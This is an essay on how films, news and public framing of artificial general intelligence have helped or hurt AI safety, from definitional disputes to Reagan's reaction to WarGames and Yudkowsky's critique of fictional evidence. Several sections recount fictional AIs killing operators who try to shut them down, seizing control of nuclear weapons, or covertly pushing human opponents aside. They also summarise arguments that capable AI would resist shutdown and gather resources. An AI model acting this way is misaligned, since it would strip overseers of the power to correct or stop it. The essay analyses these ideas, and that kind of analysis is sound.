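# How popular culture and the media have framed artificial general intelligence, and whether it has helped or hurt AI safety

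## AGI, framing and the ways public attention could affect safety

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though researchers and companies set the threshold differently. Playwrights and film-makers showed audiences machines of roughly this kind decades before anyone had a plausible way to build one. Journalists, company executives and heads of government have since presented AGI as a joke, a catastrophe, a product or a prize for whichever country builds it first. People disagree about whether this attention has helped or hurt AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Some of that disagreement arises because people use the same terms to mean different things.

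Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual field. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a statement on superintelligence in October 2025. Its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, defines the term slightly differently, as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's report on the statement, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), uses the phrase "vastly more capable than humans". Elon Musk announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had already arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, he did not say which model he meant, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions.

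Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A very capable system can still be badly aligned and competently do the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, a statement of principles from the company behind ChatGPT, asks for systems "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". Human control is a separate requirement because people may want to stop a system even if it has so far done what they asked.

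AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The best-known argument for it concerns alignment. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises the version put forward by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation in this field. In this version, an AI system that surpassed human intelligence would pursue its own goals, seek control and resources to reach them, and disempower or kill people either directly or as a side effect.

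### Why people dispute the definition of AGI

In September 2026 OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. There was no generally accepted test for AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the testers' standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzles, warns against treating even a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

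The term "AGI" is difficult partly because it conflates how many things a machine can do with how well it does them. Musser's *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* gives the pocket calculator as an example of a machine that is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word in a text, were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore argues that AGI arrived with those models. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks today's systems still fall short because a truly intelligent one would reason better after training on far less text. Many people now also use "AGI" to mean superintelligence.

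The definitions also measure different things. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet one of OpenAI's definitions without meeting the other. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities taken from human intelligence testing, each worth a tenth of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, but a zero for storing new long-term memories lowered its total.

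Later models have not ended the argument. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, requires only that AGI match most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and concludes that Anthropic's newest model "almost" meets that standard.

Any standard for AGI that refers to humans has to specify which humans. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and that there is no agreed list of tasks for comparing them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects instead that a standard based on human abilities is not general, because it leaves out every other kind of intelligence.

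Many definitions of AGI come from the companies building the systems, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes, and for several years a large commercial contract depended on the term. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its investor and commercial partner, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026) traces how this clause changed in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison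 reads as the end of the clause. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that the principles published that month by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, contained less about AGI than the company's 2018 charter.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also determines when someone can announce its arrival, and that the announcement moves company valuations and triggers or defers regulation. To show how much the definition matters, the paper examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. It tests this claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under the definition based on task performance, failed under three others, and could not be settled under the economic definition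 without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is an illustration rather than a measurement. Safety research can proceed without settling whether systems are AGI because it studies what they do, but public argument about AGI can't avoid the term as easily.

### Framing, ridicule and salience

Framing means choosing which features of a subject to stress, which shapes how an audience understands it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) gives the example of recycling. In the decades after the Second World War, the phrase "resource recovery" covered both recycling and burning garbage, which hid the advantages of recycling. Supporters of recycling changed the phrase to "resource recovery and recycling", the advantages became easier to see, and the industry expanded rapidly. Anthis and colleagues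 studied newspaper articles and social media posts about AI and conducted 57 interviews with people who work on it. They found people promoting rival frames in three main debates, one of which was whether to slow AI development down or speed it up.

Ridicule frames a concern as laughable, so people who raise it lose credibility. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people with addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". People whom listeners put in the second group have to show that they are serious before they can argue anything else. Drezner is more forgiving. He argues that there are very few historical cases of a new technology threatening everyone, so experts and citizens alike turn to the vivid examples they have, most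 of which are fictional.

An issue's salience is how high people rank it among the problems they want addressed, which is different from their opinion on it. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That figure measures agreement, not salience, and a person who gave that answer can still vote based on rents and hospital bills. Politicians rarely lose seats over an issue with wide agreement but low salience.

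### Believing in the danger and believing in the power

The public can come to believe that AGI would be dangerous, or that it is powerful and near, and people can hold either belief without the other. The three manifestos that Oldenburg and Papyshev compare take different positions on these beliefs. MIRI asserts both the danger and the power. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen promises enormous power and treats those who see danger as "Luddites" influenced by Frankenstein and Terminator. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harms to marginalised communities, neither fears AI as an existential threat nor celebrates it as an engine of growth. A viewer could reasonably come away from a film with the remaining combination, believing that AGI would be terrible but is centuries away or make-believe.

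A warning that a machine would be dangerous usually also conveys that it would work, because it is hard to alarm people about it otherwise. The Future of Life Institute press release says in a single sentence that leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years and that they are warning about it. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, insisted that superintelligence "isn't just hype" and pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars behind it. A worried citizen may read such statements as a reason to stop, but an investor or a defence planner could read them as evidence that the technology is worth pursuing.

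Some speakers deliberately use urgent language to draw attention to AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he admitted using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

Ridicule, too, can target either belief. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who even talked about building thinking machines was considered a "nutcase". Such mockery of would-be builders could hold back work on AGI as well as worry about it, which makes it harder to judge whether ridicule was bad for safety.

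### Four routes from public framing to safety

Public framing can affect whether an AI system is safe only through people's decisions, most obviously those of voters. Voters who think AGI is dangerous, and care enough to reward or punish politicians over it, can push governments towards testing rules, liability or an outright ban. US opinion appears to favour such measures. The Future of Life Institute newsletter cites polling in which nearly 70 percent of voters, and 70 percent of Republicans, call oversight of AI companies extremely or very important. But the institute campaigns for such rules and frames its numbers accordingly. Its poll found 5 percent in favour of the unregulated status quo, and its president, Max Tegmark, announced that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", a figure that seems to count everyone who did not favour the status quo. Voters can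 also push for faster development, either because they hear only about AGI's power and want the benefits sooner, or because they fear a foreign government's AI.

Officials can move ahead of voters or lag behind them. A minister who expects to be laughed at for discussing AGI will avoid it, so government action probably increases as the subject becomes more respectable. The kind of action is less certain, because an official convinced that AGI is near may regulate it or may decide that the country needs its own. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite an earlier comparison of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, in which all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and promises and investments then created pressure for more of both. They also share a version of the distraction objection, the claim that talk of AI existential risk draws attention away from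 harms AI does now. If officials have limited time for AI, a frightening story about the future could leave them less time for those present harms, even where it leads to new rules.

Belief in AGI's power matters most for its effect on the incentive to race. In an AI arms race, rival companies or states become less cautious to avoid falling behind. OpenAI raised this concern in its charter and promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later referred to the same promise. Publicity about AGI's power raises both the value of winning and the suspicion that someone else is about to win, which encourages haste. Belief in AGI's danger could slow everyone down if rivals share it and can see one another holding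 back. If they can't, it may speed them up, because a developer who fears that someone careless will build AGI has a reason to build it first. OpenAI makes a mild form of this argument in its charter, where it says it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

Attention also affects who enters the field and who pays them. Few students choose a speciality that their professors laugh at, so ridicule should keep people out of safety research, and serious coverage should bring in recruits and donors. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that predictions of AI doom have influenced funding priorities in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. But the same coverage also attracts people who build AI, and their investors, who spend far more. Musser credits the term AGI with steering trillions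 of dollars. The net effect on safety depends on how much each side gains. OpenAI has similarly said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to rise, but also that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. If that is right, some spending on capability helps safety as well, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view because it sells capable models.

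### Three claims about the record

Three claims recur in arguments about the effects of this publicity. The broadest is that films and news coverage change how likely, near or dangerous people think AGI is, rather than merely reflecting fears they already had. Each of the four routes could start with such a change in the beliefs of voters, officials, developers or prospective researchers.

A narrower claim is that ridicule kept governments from taking the risk seriously, because officials who might have acted earlier avoided a subject associated with killer robots. There are more ordinary explanations, such as officials having more pressing business or seeing no evidence that AGI was close.

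The remaining claim is that a low public profile could have delayed an arms race. This argument, which dates from 2017, holds that keeping AGI out of serious public discussion gives safety research time before companies and states begin to compete in earnest. It is in tension with the claim about ridicule, because the mockery that kept officials from acting on the danger of AGI may also have kept them from noticing what they could gain from it.

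## Machine rebellion in fiction, and two films that reached a president, 1920–2001

Stories in which machines turn on their makers are older than the electronic computer, and they gave many people their first account of what AGI might do. Some come close to the technical argument for AI existential risk, while others teach nearly the opposite. It is harder to show that any such story has influenced a government. The best evidence comes from 1983, when US President Ronald Reagan watched two films about nuclear war.

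### What the machines want, and how the stories end

Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Its robots are artificial people made of a synthetic living substance, and a factory sells them as cheap workers and later as soldiers. A scientist at the factory makes some of them more like humans, and these robots come to resent taking orders from people less capable than they are. Their leader wants to be a master. The robots kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They then nearly die out because someone has burned the only instructions for making more.

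Isaac Asimov, an American science fiction writer, disliked this plot and invented robots that could not rebel. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) describes his Three Laws of Robotics as ethical guidelines to keep humans safe. The first law forbids a robot to injure a person or let one come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. Many of the stories concern what goes wrong when robots follow these rules. In "Runaround" (1942), a man casually orders a robot to fetch a chemical from a dangerous pool on Mercury. The robot circles the pool at the distance where the weak order and its strong instinct for self-protection cancel out, and the man's partner has to risk his own life to break the deadlock. In "The Evitable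 Conflict" (1950), the machines that manage the world economy conclude that they can best protect humanity by staying in charge, so they quietly push their opponents out of positions of influence. Nobody stops them, and Asimov's robot expert thinks this may be wonderful.

HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), knows the true purpose of the voyage, which the planners have hidden from the two astronauts who are awake. When HAL reports a fault that does not exist, the astronauts discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips and kills one of them, along with three crew members in hibernation. The survivor gets back into the ship and pulls out HAL's memory modules one at a time. HAL tells him the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it", a line played in *Cineplexity*, a radio discussion of films about killer AI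 (Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow, 2026). Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the story with Kubrick, later attributed the breakdown to a conflict between HAL's duty to report accurately and its orders to keep a secret.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer sealed inside a mountain and tells it to keep the peace. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. The computers then merge and announce that they will end war by ruling the world. Engineers try to overload the system and secretly disarm the missiles, but Colossus catches and kills them. The film ends with Colossus still in control, telling its designer that he will come to love it.

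In *WarGames* (1983), the US military worries that soldiers might hesitate to launch missiles, so it hands the job to a computer. A teenager looking for video games dials into the computer and starts a game about nuclear war. According to WTOP News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), the computer doesn't recognise the difference between a game and real life. It keeps trying to win, searching for the real launch codes after the boy has stopped playing. The boy and the man who programmed it get it to play noughts and crosses against itself, then to simulate every possible nuclear war. It finds that no strategy wins and gives up.

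Skynet, in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel, is a military network that makes US strategic defence decisions in place of humans. WTOP News' *For some, so-called ‘Skynet Day’ came too close to sci-fi* (2026) reports that in the sequel Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997 and attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die. Before the attack, its frightened operators try to switch it off. Skynet wants to survive and regards humans as the threat. When the survivors start to win, it sends a humanoid killer back in time to murder their leader's mother. She crushes the killer in a factory press, and in the sequel she helps destroy the research that would have produced Skynet.

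When *The Matrix* (1999) begins, the machines have already won a war. They keep people in tanks as a source of power and keep their minds in a simulated world. One of the programs that police the simulation calls human beings a disease. A hacker named Neo learns to break its rules and destroys that program, but the machines still hold most of humanity when the film ends.

Three of these machines, Colossus, the *WarGames* computer and Skynet, start out as weapons. This fits a pattern in Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's 2019 survey of 300 fictional and non-fictional works about AI, which Baker uses as a framework. Cave and Dihal paired each hope for AI with a fear, matching the hope of dominating one's enemies with the fear of an uprising. The builders in these films want a machine powerful enough to protect them, and that power makes it dangerous when they lose control of it.

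### How the plots compare with the technical argument

The technical argument developed alongside the films, and I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, worked on both. In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined such a machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction.

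Kubrick then took Good on as an adviser for *2001*, but the film contains no intelligence explosion. HAL is a very good computer that doesn't improve itself, and one man can take it apart with a screwdriver-like tool. Good began the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that "survival" should probably read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

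Good's paper did not explain why a machine might fail to be docile. Later writers argued that designers give a machine an objective that captures only part of what they want. The machine then pursues that objective, and almost any objective is easier to achieve if the machine keeps running, gathers resources and stops people from changing the plan. Steve Omohundro set out this reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In MIRI's version of the argument, the machine could therefore kill people without being hostile to them.

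These stories usually make the machine hostile to people. Čapek's robots resent their owners, Skynet sees people as an enemy, and the program in *The Matrix* despises them. In the technical argument, people die as a side effect of what the machine is doing, roughly as ants die when a builder pours a foundation. Baker quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that anthropomorphizing superintelligence, or imagining it with a human mind, is "a most fecund source of misconceptions". One practical misconception is that a polite machine with no grievance must be safe. HAL illustrates the danger better, because it stays courteous throughout and kills for the sake of the mission. The science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel makes a related point in the discussion with Nadworny and colleagues, saying that machines like HAL go wrong despite their makers' best intentions.

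Skynet's trouble begins at the precise minute it becomes self-aware. The technical argument doesn't depend on a machine becoming self-aware or having feelings. A chess program beats its opponent without any experience of wanting to win, and a more general system could resist its operators without any experience of wanting to. Viewers who expect an awakening may therefore look for the wrong warning sign and dismiss the danger whenever an expert says that a system is not conscious. *Colossus* comes closer to the argument about badly specified goals. The computer's makers ask for peace and get it, but they never specified that people should remain free. Asimov's economic machines go wrong in a similar way, even though their rules are better.

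The robot body matters less in these films than on their posters. Skynet kills three billion people as software with access to missiles, and the metal skeletons come later. Colossus never leaves its mountain, and HAL uses doors, life support and a small maintenance craft. These are fairly good pictures of a system that acts through whatever people have connected to it. But audiences mostly remember Arnold Schwarzenegger's robot, and someone who thinks of AGI as a robot will probably assume it is safe without a robot body.

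A film also needs a fight that somebody might win. In the technical argument, a system much more capable than people would have no reason to fight until it was sure of winning, so there might be no war at all. *R.U.R.* and *Colossus* allow for human defeat, but the more popular films give the humans a hero and a weak point to attack. The hopeless version of the technical argument depends on a disputed assumption, that the gap in ability will be large or that the system will wait until it is. If the first AI systems to resist control are only slightly more capable than people, or are brilliant at some things and poor at others, people might catch them, contain the damage and learn from it.

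The films are most accurate in showing machines that resist being switched off. In the sequel to *The Terminator*, as Nadworny and colleagues note, the operators try to pull the plug and Skynet fights back. HAL and Colossus also kill people who are trying to disable them. Omohundro's argument predicts this behaviour because a machine that is switched off can't achieve whatever goal it has. Even a computer whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to resist. Skynet seems to value survival for its own sake, but its operators would face the same resistance if it didn't.

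The films also give a good account of why people hand over control. In *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, officials remove humans from the decision because humans are slow or unreliable. In *Colossus* (1970), two rival governments secretly build the same kind of machine, and each learns of the other's only after switching on its own. This is close to what people now call an AI arms race.

Few films have put the whole argument together. *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, an essay on a forum for people worried about AI, complains that the public brushes off "Terminator-style dangers" as silly science fiction, and advises filmmakers to forget Terminator and HAL entirely. One reader replied that an AI that was only trying to do what people had told it might be scarier than an evil one. Experiments and surveys on whether films have changed what people believe about AI came much later than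 the films.

### *WarGames* and computer security

*WarGames* opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983. The *Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), the White House's official log of his movements, shows that he watched it at Camp David the next day and met congressional leaders on 8 June to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. The journalist Fred Kaplan, drawing on interviews with participants and documents in Reagan's presidential library, describes the meeting in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016). By his account, Reagan put down his notes, asked whether anyone had seen the film and described the plot in detail, while some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told him that the problem was "much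 worse than you think".

Vessey could answer quickly because a few people inside the government had known about the problem for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the military, had warned in April 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared computer network. Vessey passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. Latham knew that the NSA was already breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he assumed that others could do the same to the United States. Ware had also advised the film's two screenwriters, so the film brought Reagan a warning that Ware had been giving for sixteen years. When the screenwriters worried that nobody could really dial into an air-defence computer, Ware told them that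 some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends.

Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984, fifteen months after his question. Its text, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984), warns that government and private computer systems are open to foreign spies, terrorist groups and criminals. It sets up a steering group of senior officials and makes the director of the NSA responsible for examining government systems and setting minimum standards for protecting them. The strongest evidence for the film's influence is that Kaplan names Latham, who answered Reagan's question, as the directive's main author.

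Documents from the time complicate the story. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is an early draft of the directive with an internal cover sheet dated 7 September. On the cover sheet, a CIA official reports that a member of the National Security Council staff has convened a working group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, which fits Kaplan's account. But it was revising an existing policy, and the cover sheet does not mention the film. The official also notes that adding computers to the draft significantly changed its scope and that the NSA's role was controversial. The surviving papers don't show whether the film helped to get computers into the directive or raised the priority of a revision that officials would have carried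 out anyway.

Even without *WarGames*, the federal government would probably have adopted some policy on computer security by the middle of the decade, though perhaps later and in a different form. In the summer of 1983 the FBI tracked down the 414s, young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at a nuclear weapons laboratory and a cancer hospital. A House subcommittee published its own report on computer security in April 1984. *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found the directive in line with the main thrust of the subcommittee's recommendations on sensitive information.

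The film set off a quick official response, but the directive Reagan signed gave the NSA, whose job was spying on foreigners, a role in protecting civilian computers. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, got a law through Congress to override it.

The Washington Times (2018) reports that *WarGames* troubled Reagan for a long time, and links this to his fear of an accidental launch and his support for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight. The film can't have caused that plan, because Reagan announced it in March 1983, more than two months before he saw *WarGames*. It may have strengthened a view he already held.

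### *The Day After* and arms control

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the area around Lawrence, Kansas. Its audience is usually estimated at about 100 million people, a figure few television dramas have approached. Craig (2023), in a work also titled *The Day After*, writes that half the nation watched, a slight exaggeration for a country of about 234 million.

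Reagan had watched a tape of the film at Camp David on 10 October. In his *Diary Entry* for that day (1983), he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig argues that the events of that autumn, including this viewing, led Reagan to starkly reverse his rhetoric and policy. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. In January 1984 he gave a televised speech calling for dialogue, and in December 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles.

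The rest of the diary entry complicates this reading. Reagan concluded that the country must do everything it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". A supporter of disarmament could agree with the second aim, but deterrence was already Reagan's policy. Gizmodo argues that he thought the film validated his tough approach to the Soviets. His *Diary Entry* of 18 November 1983, two days before the broadcast, supports that view. In it he dismissed the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to "take it over" as an argument for continuing existing policy. His secretary of state, George Shultz, was to appear on ABC straight after the broadcast.

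The November entry also contains evidence that Reagan changed his mind, although he did not attribute the change to the film. He wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them it had no intention of doing so, and that he and Shultz had discussed new channels to them. On the same day, his defence secretary and General Vessey took him through the complete US plan for responding to a nuclear attack, and he called the briefing "a most sobering experience". These thoughts and the briefing came in the same weeks as the film, so their effects are hard to separate.

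Several other explanations are at least as strong. Reagan disliked nuclear weapons before he saw either film. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* calls him one of the most nuclear-averse presidents of the Cold War, and describes his first full briefing on the war plans in February 1982. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and in November a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons alarmed some Soviet officials. The National Security Archive (2013) quotes Reagan's response to intelligence about this war scare, that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and reports that he wanted to explore the matter with them face to face. His own remarks give a more direct reason for seeking talks than a television film does.

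Historians also disagree about what influenced the government as a whole. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner draws on interviews with officials to argue that they listened to critics of the arms race, which would give much of the credit to the mass movement against nuclear weapons. A film that 100 million people watched could have influenced policy by helping that movement, rather than through its effect on Reagan. For the 1987 treaty itself, War on the Rocks credits Reagan's ambition, the bureaucratic skill of his negotiator Paul Nitze, and the wish of Gorbachev, who did not come to power until March 1985, to reduce or even eliminate nuclear weapons. The diary shows that *The Day After* affected Reagan's mood, and he may have negotiated with more urgency because of it, but the diary does not show that he would have chosen a different policy without the film.

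### Why officials could act on these films

Reagan and the viewers of *The Day After* already accepted that nuclear weapons were a danger, and the film showed what they could do to an ordinary American town. The governments involved already had negotiators, draft treaties and missiles they could count, so a president who wanted to reduce the danger could act immediately. The danger in *WarGames* needed a little more confirmation, which Vessey supplied in a week because the vulnerable computers existed and people in his own building understood them.

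*WarGames* contains two warnings, that an outsider could break into a military computer and that a government could put a machine in charge of its missiles and then be unable to stop it. According to Kaplan, Reagan asked whether someone could break into the country's most sensitive computers, and NSDD-145 is about interception and unauthorised access. The warning about handing control to a machine produced no comparable directive. The comparison is suggestive because the same president got both warnings from the same film in the same week, and the government acted on the one that officials could check.

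If a president had seen *The Terminator* in 1984 and asked his generals about Skynet, they would have given a different answer. The United States had no such system, no laboratory was close to building one, and Good's paper was an argument rather than a verifiable finding. WTOP News reports that Cameron has since said, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen". But officials had no system to inspect and no agency to instruct, so it was reasonable for them to do nothing.

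*The Terminator* entered defence policy as a figure of speech. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Ian Reynolds (2023) collected examples from US officials. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", the problem of knowing what a lethal machine with AI would do. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, used a film that warned against building such machines to ask how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made faster decisions, even bad ones. By then officials could discuss armed robots and targeting software as real technologies, but not superintelligence. Reynolds worries that this language draws attention away from everyday military uses of AI, such as data analysis and targeting, and encourages a faster build-up, since no country wants its rivals alone to have such weapons.

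## Ridicule and official indifference, 2000–2017

In 2000 most computer scientists avoided the subject of AGI. In 2016 a US president discussed it in a magazine interview, but governments still did very little about it. People who worried about AI existential risk often blamed ridicule for the inaction. Ridicule was common, but most experts and officials also sincerely believed that AGI was decades away. The two explanations are hard to separate, because people laugh more easily at a danger they think is remote.

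### How ridicule keeps people quiet

Suppose a researcher privately thinks that AGI could be dangerous. If she says so, her colleagues may start to treat her as a crank, and one voice is unlikely to change anything. So she keeps quiet, and so do the others who agree with her. Each of them notices that nobody else seems worried and concludes that the experts have studied the risk and dismissed it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. In a 1993 study, for example, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were on average less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed other students were. An official who asks the experts for advice hears no concern from them either, and he also has to worry about press coverage.

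AI researchers had a particular reason to fear looking foolish. Earlier researchers had twice promised far more than they could deliver, and funders withdrew in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods known as AI winters. Those who stayed in the field learned to describe their work modestly. John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". Talking about AGI was riskier still. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, later told *MIT Technology Review* that doing so in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe", and that people at conferences were still rolling their eyes when DeepMind started in 2010.

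According to the blog post *Don't be silly*, computer science departments implicitly banned open discussion of human-level AI, and researchers had to say that they worked on "machine learning". The post names no department, and there was also an innocent reason to prefer "machine learning", which describes statistical methods more precisely than "AI" does. People interested in AGI could also discuss it at an annual conference that Goertzel and others began holding in 2008, though most of the field ignored it.

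Fear of another AI winter persisted. In 2016 the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, told the White House that exaggerated beliefs about AI lead to disappointment and then to a backlash against research. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) includes an extract from the group's letter. This caution made safety harder to discuss, because it is hard to describe concretely what a machine as capable as a person might do without sounding like science fiction. Researchers who wanted to seem serious had to be vague or change the subject.

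Frightening fiction doesn't always make its subject seem laughable. *The Andromeda Strain*, a novel and then a 1971 film about a deadly microbe, was still familiar when biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules for splicing genes. Few people laughed at them, probably because they were discussing experiments they could already do in their laboratories.

### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

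Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, found that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people usually brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He named this mistake in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461. He set out the full argument in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

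Someone who wants to know how often revolutions fail can study many real ones, but a film's events are invented, and its writer chose them because they make a good story. Yudkowsky takes an example from Bostrom, who pointed out that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, even though that may be much more likely than a heroic victory over robot soldiers. Correcting for this bias would not be enough, because a story also has to specify details, such as which weapon the hero is holding, even where a forecaster would give only a probability or admit that she doesn't know.

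Yudkowsky then borrows from information theory, in which each bit of evidence doubles the odds on a hypothesis. A scenario as detailed as machines keeping people in capsules might be one of 2<sup>100</sup> equally detailed possibilities. Raising its odds to one to four would take 98 bits of evidence, and making it nearly certain would take only a handful more. The numbers are illustrative, but almost all the evidence is needed just to find a scenario worth asking about. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step and considers only whether the answer is yes or no.

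Few viewers believe the Terminator films, but the films still affect how the rest think about AI. Yudkowsky argues that these viewers treat the story as a historical precedent, as if it had happened on another planet. The discussion then turns to who would win a war with robots, and someone who rejects that scenario can feel that she has dealt with the danger. Yudkowsky admits to making the same mistake. In a discussion of brain implants, he indignantly defended a character from a Vernor Vinge novel because the man had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character was fictional.

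Yudkowsky measured none of this. He relied on laboratory findings about how stray information sways judgement, some of which have held up better than others. He wrote that glimpsing a single word can strongly influence people's estimates, but other psychologists have failed to reproduce the results of several well-known experiments of this kind. The evidence for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, has held up much better. Showing that films sway judgement in the same way would still require separate evidence.

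If, as he argues, a story is no evidence that something will happen, then people also have no reason to dismiss AGI just because it sounds like science fiction.

### The publicity of 2014

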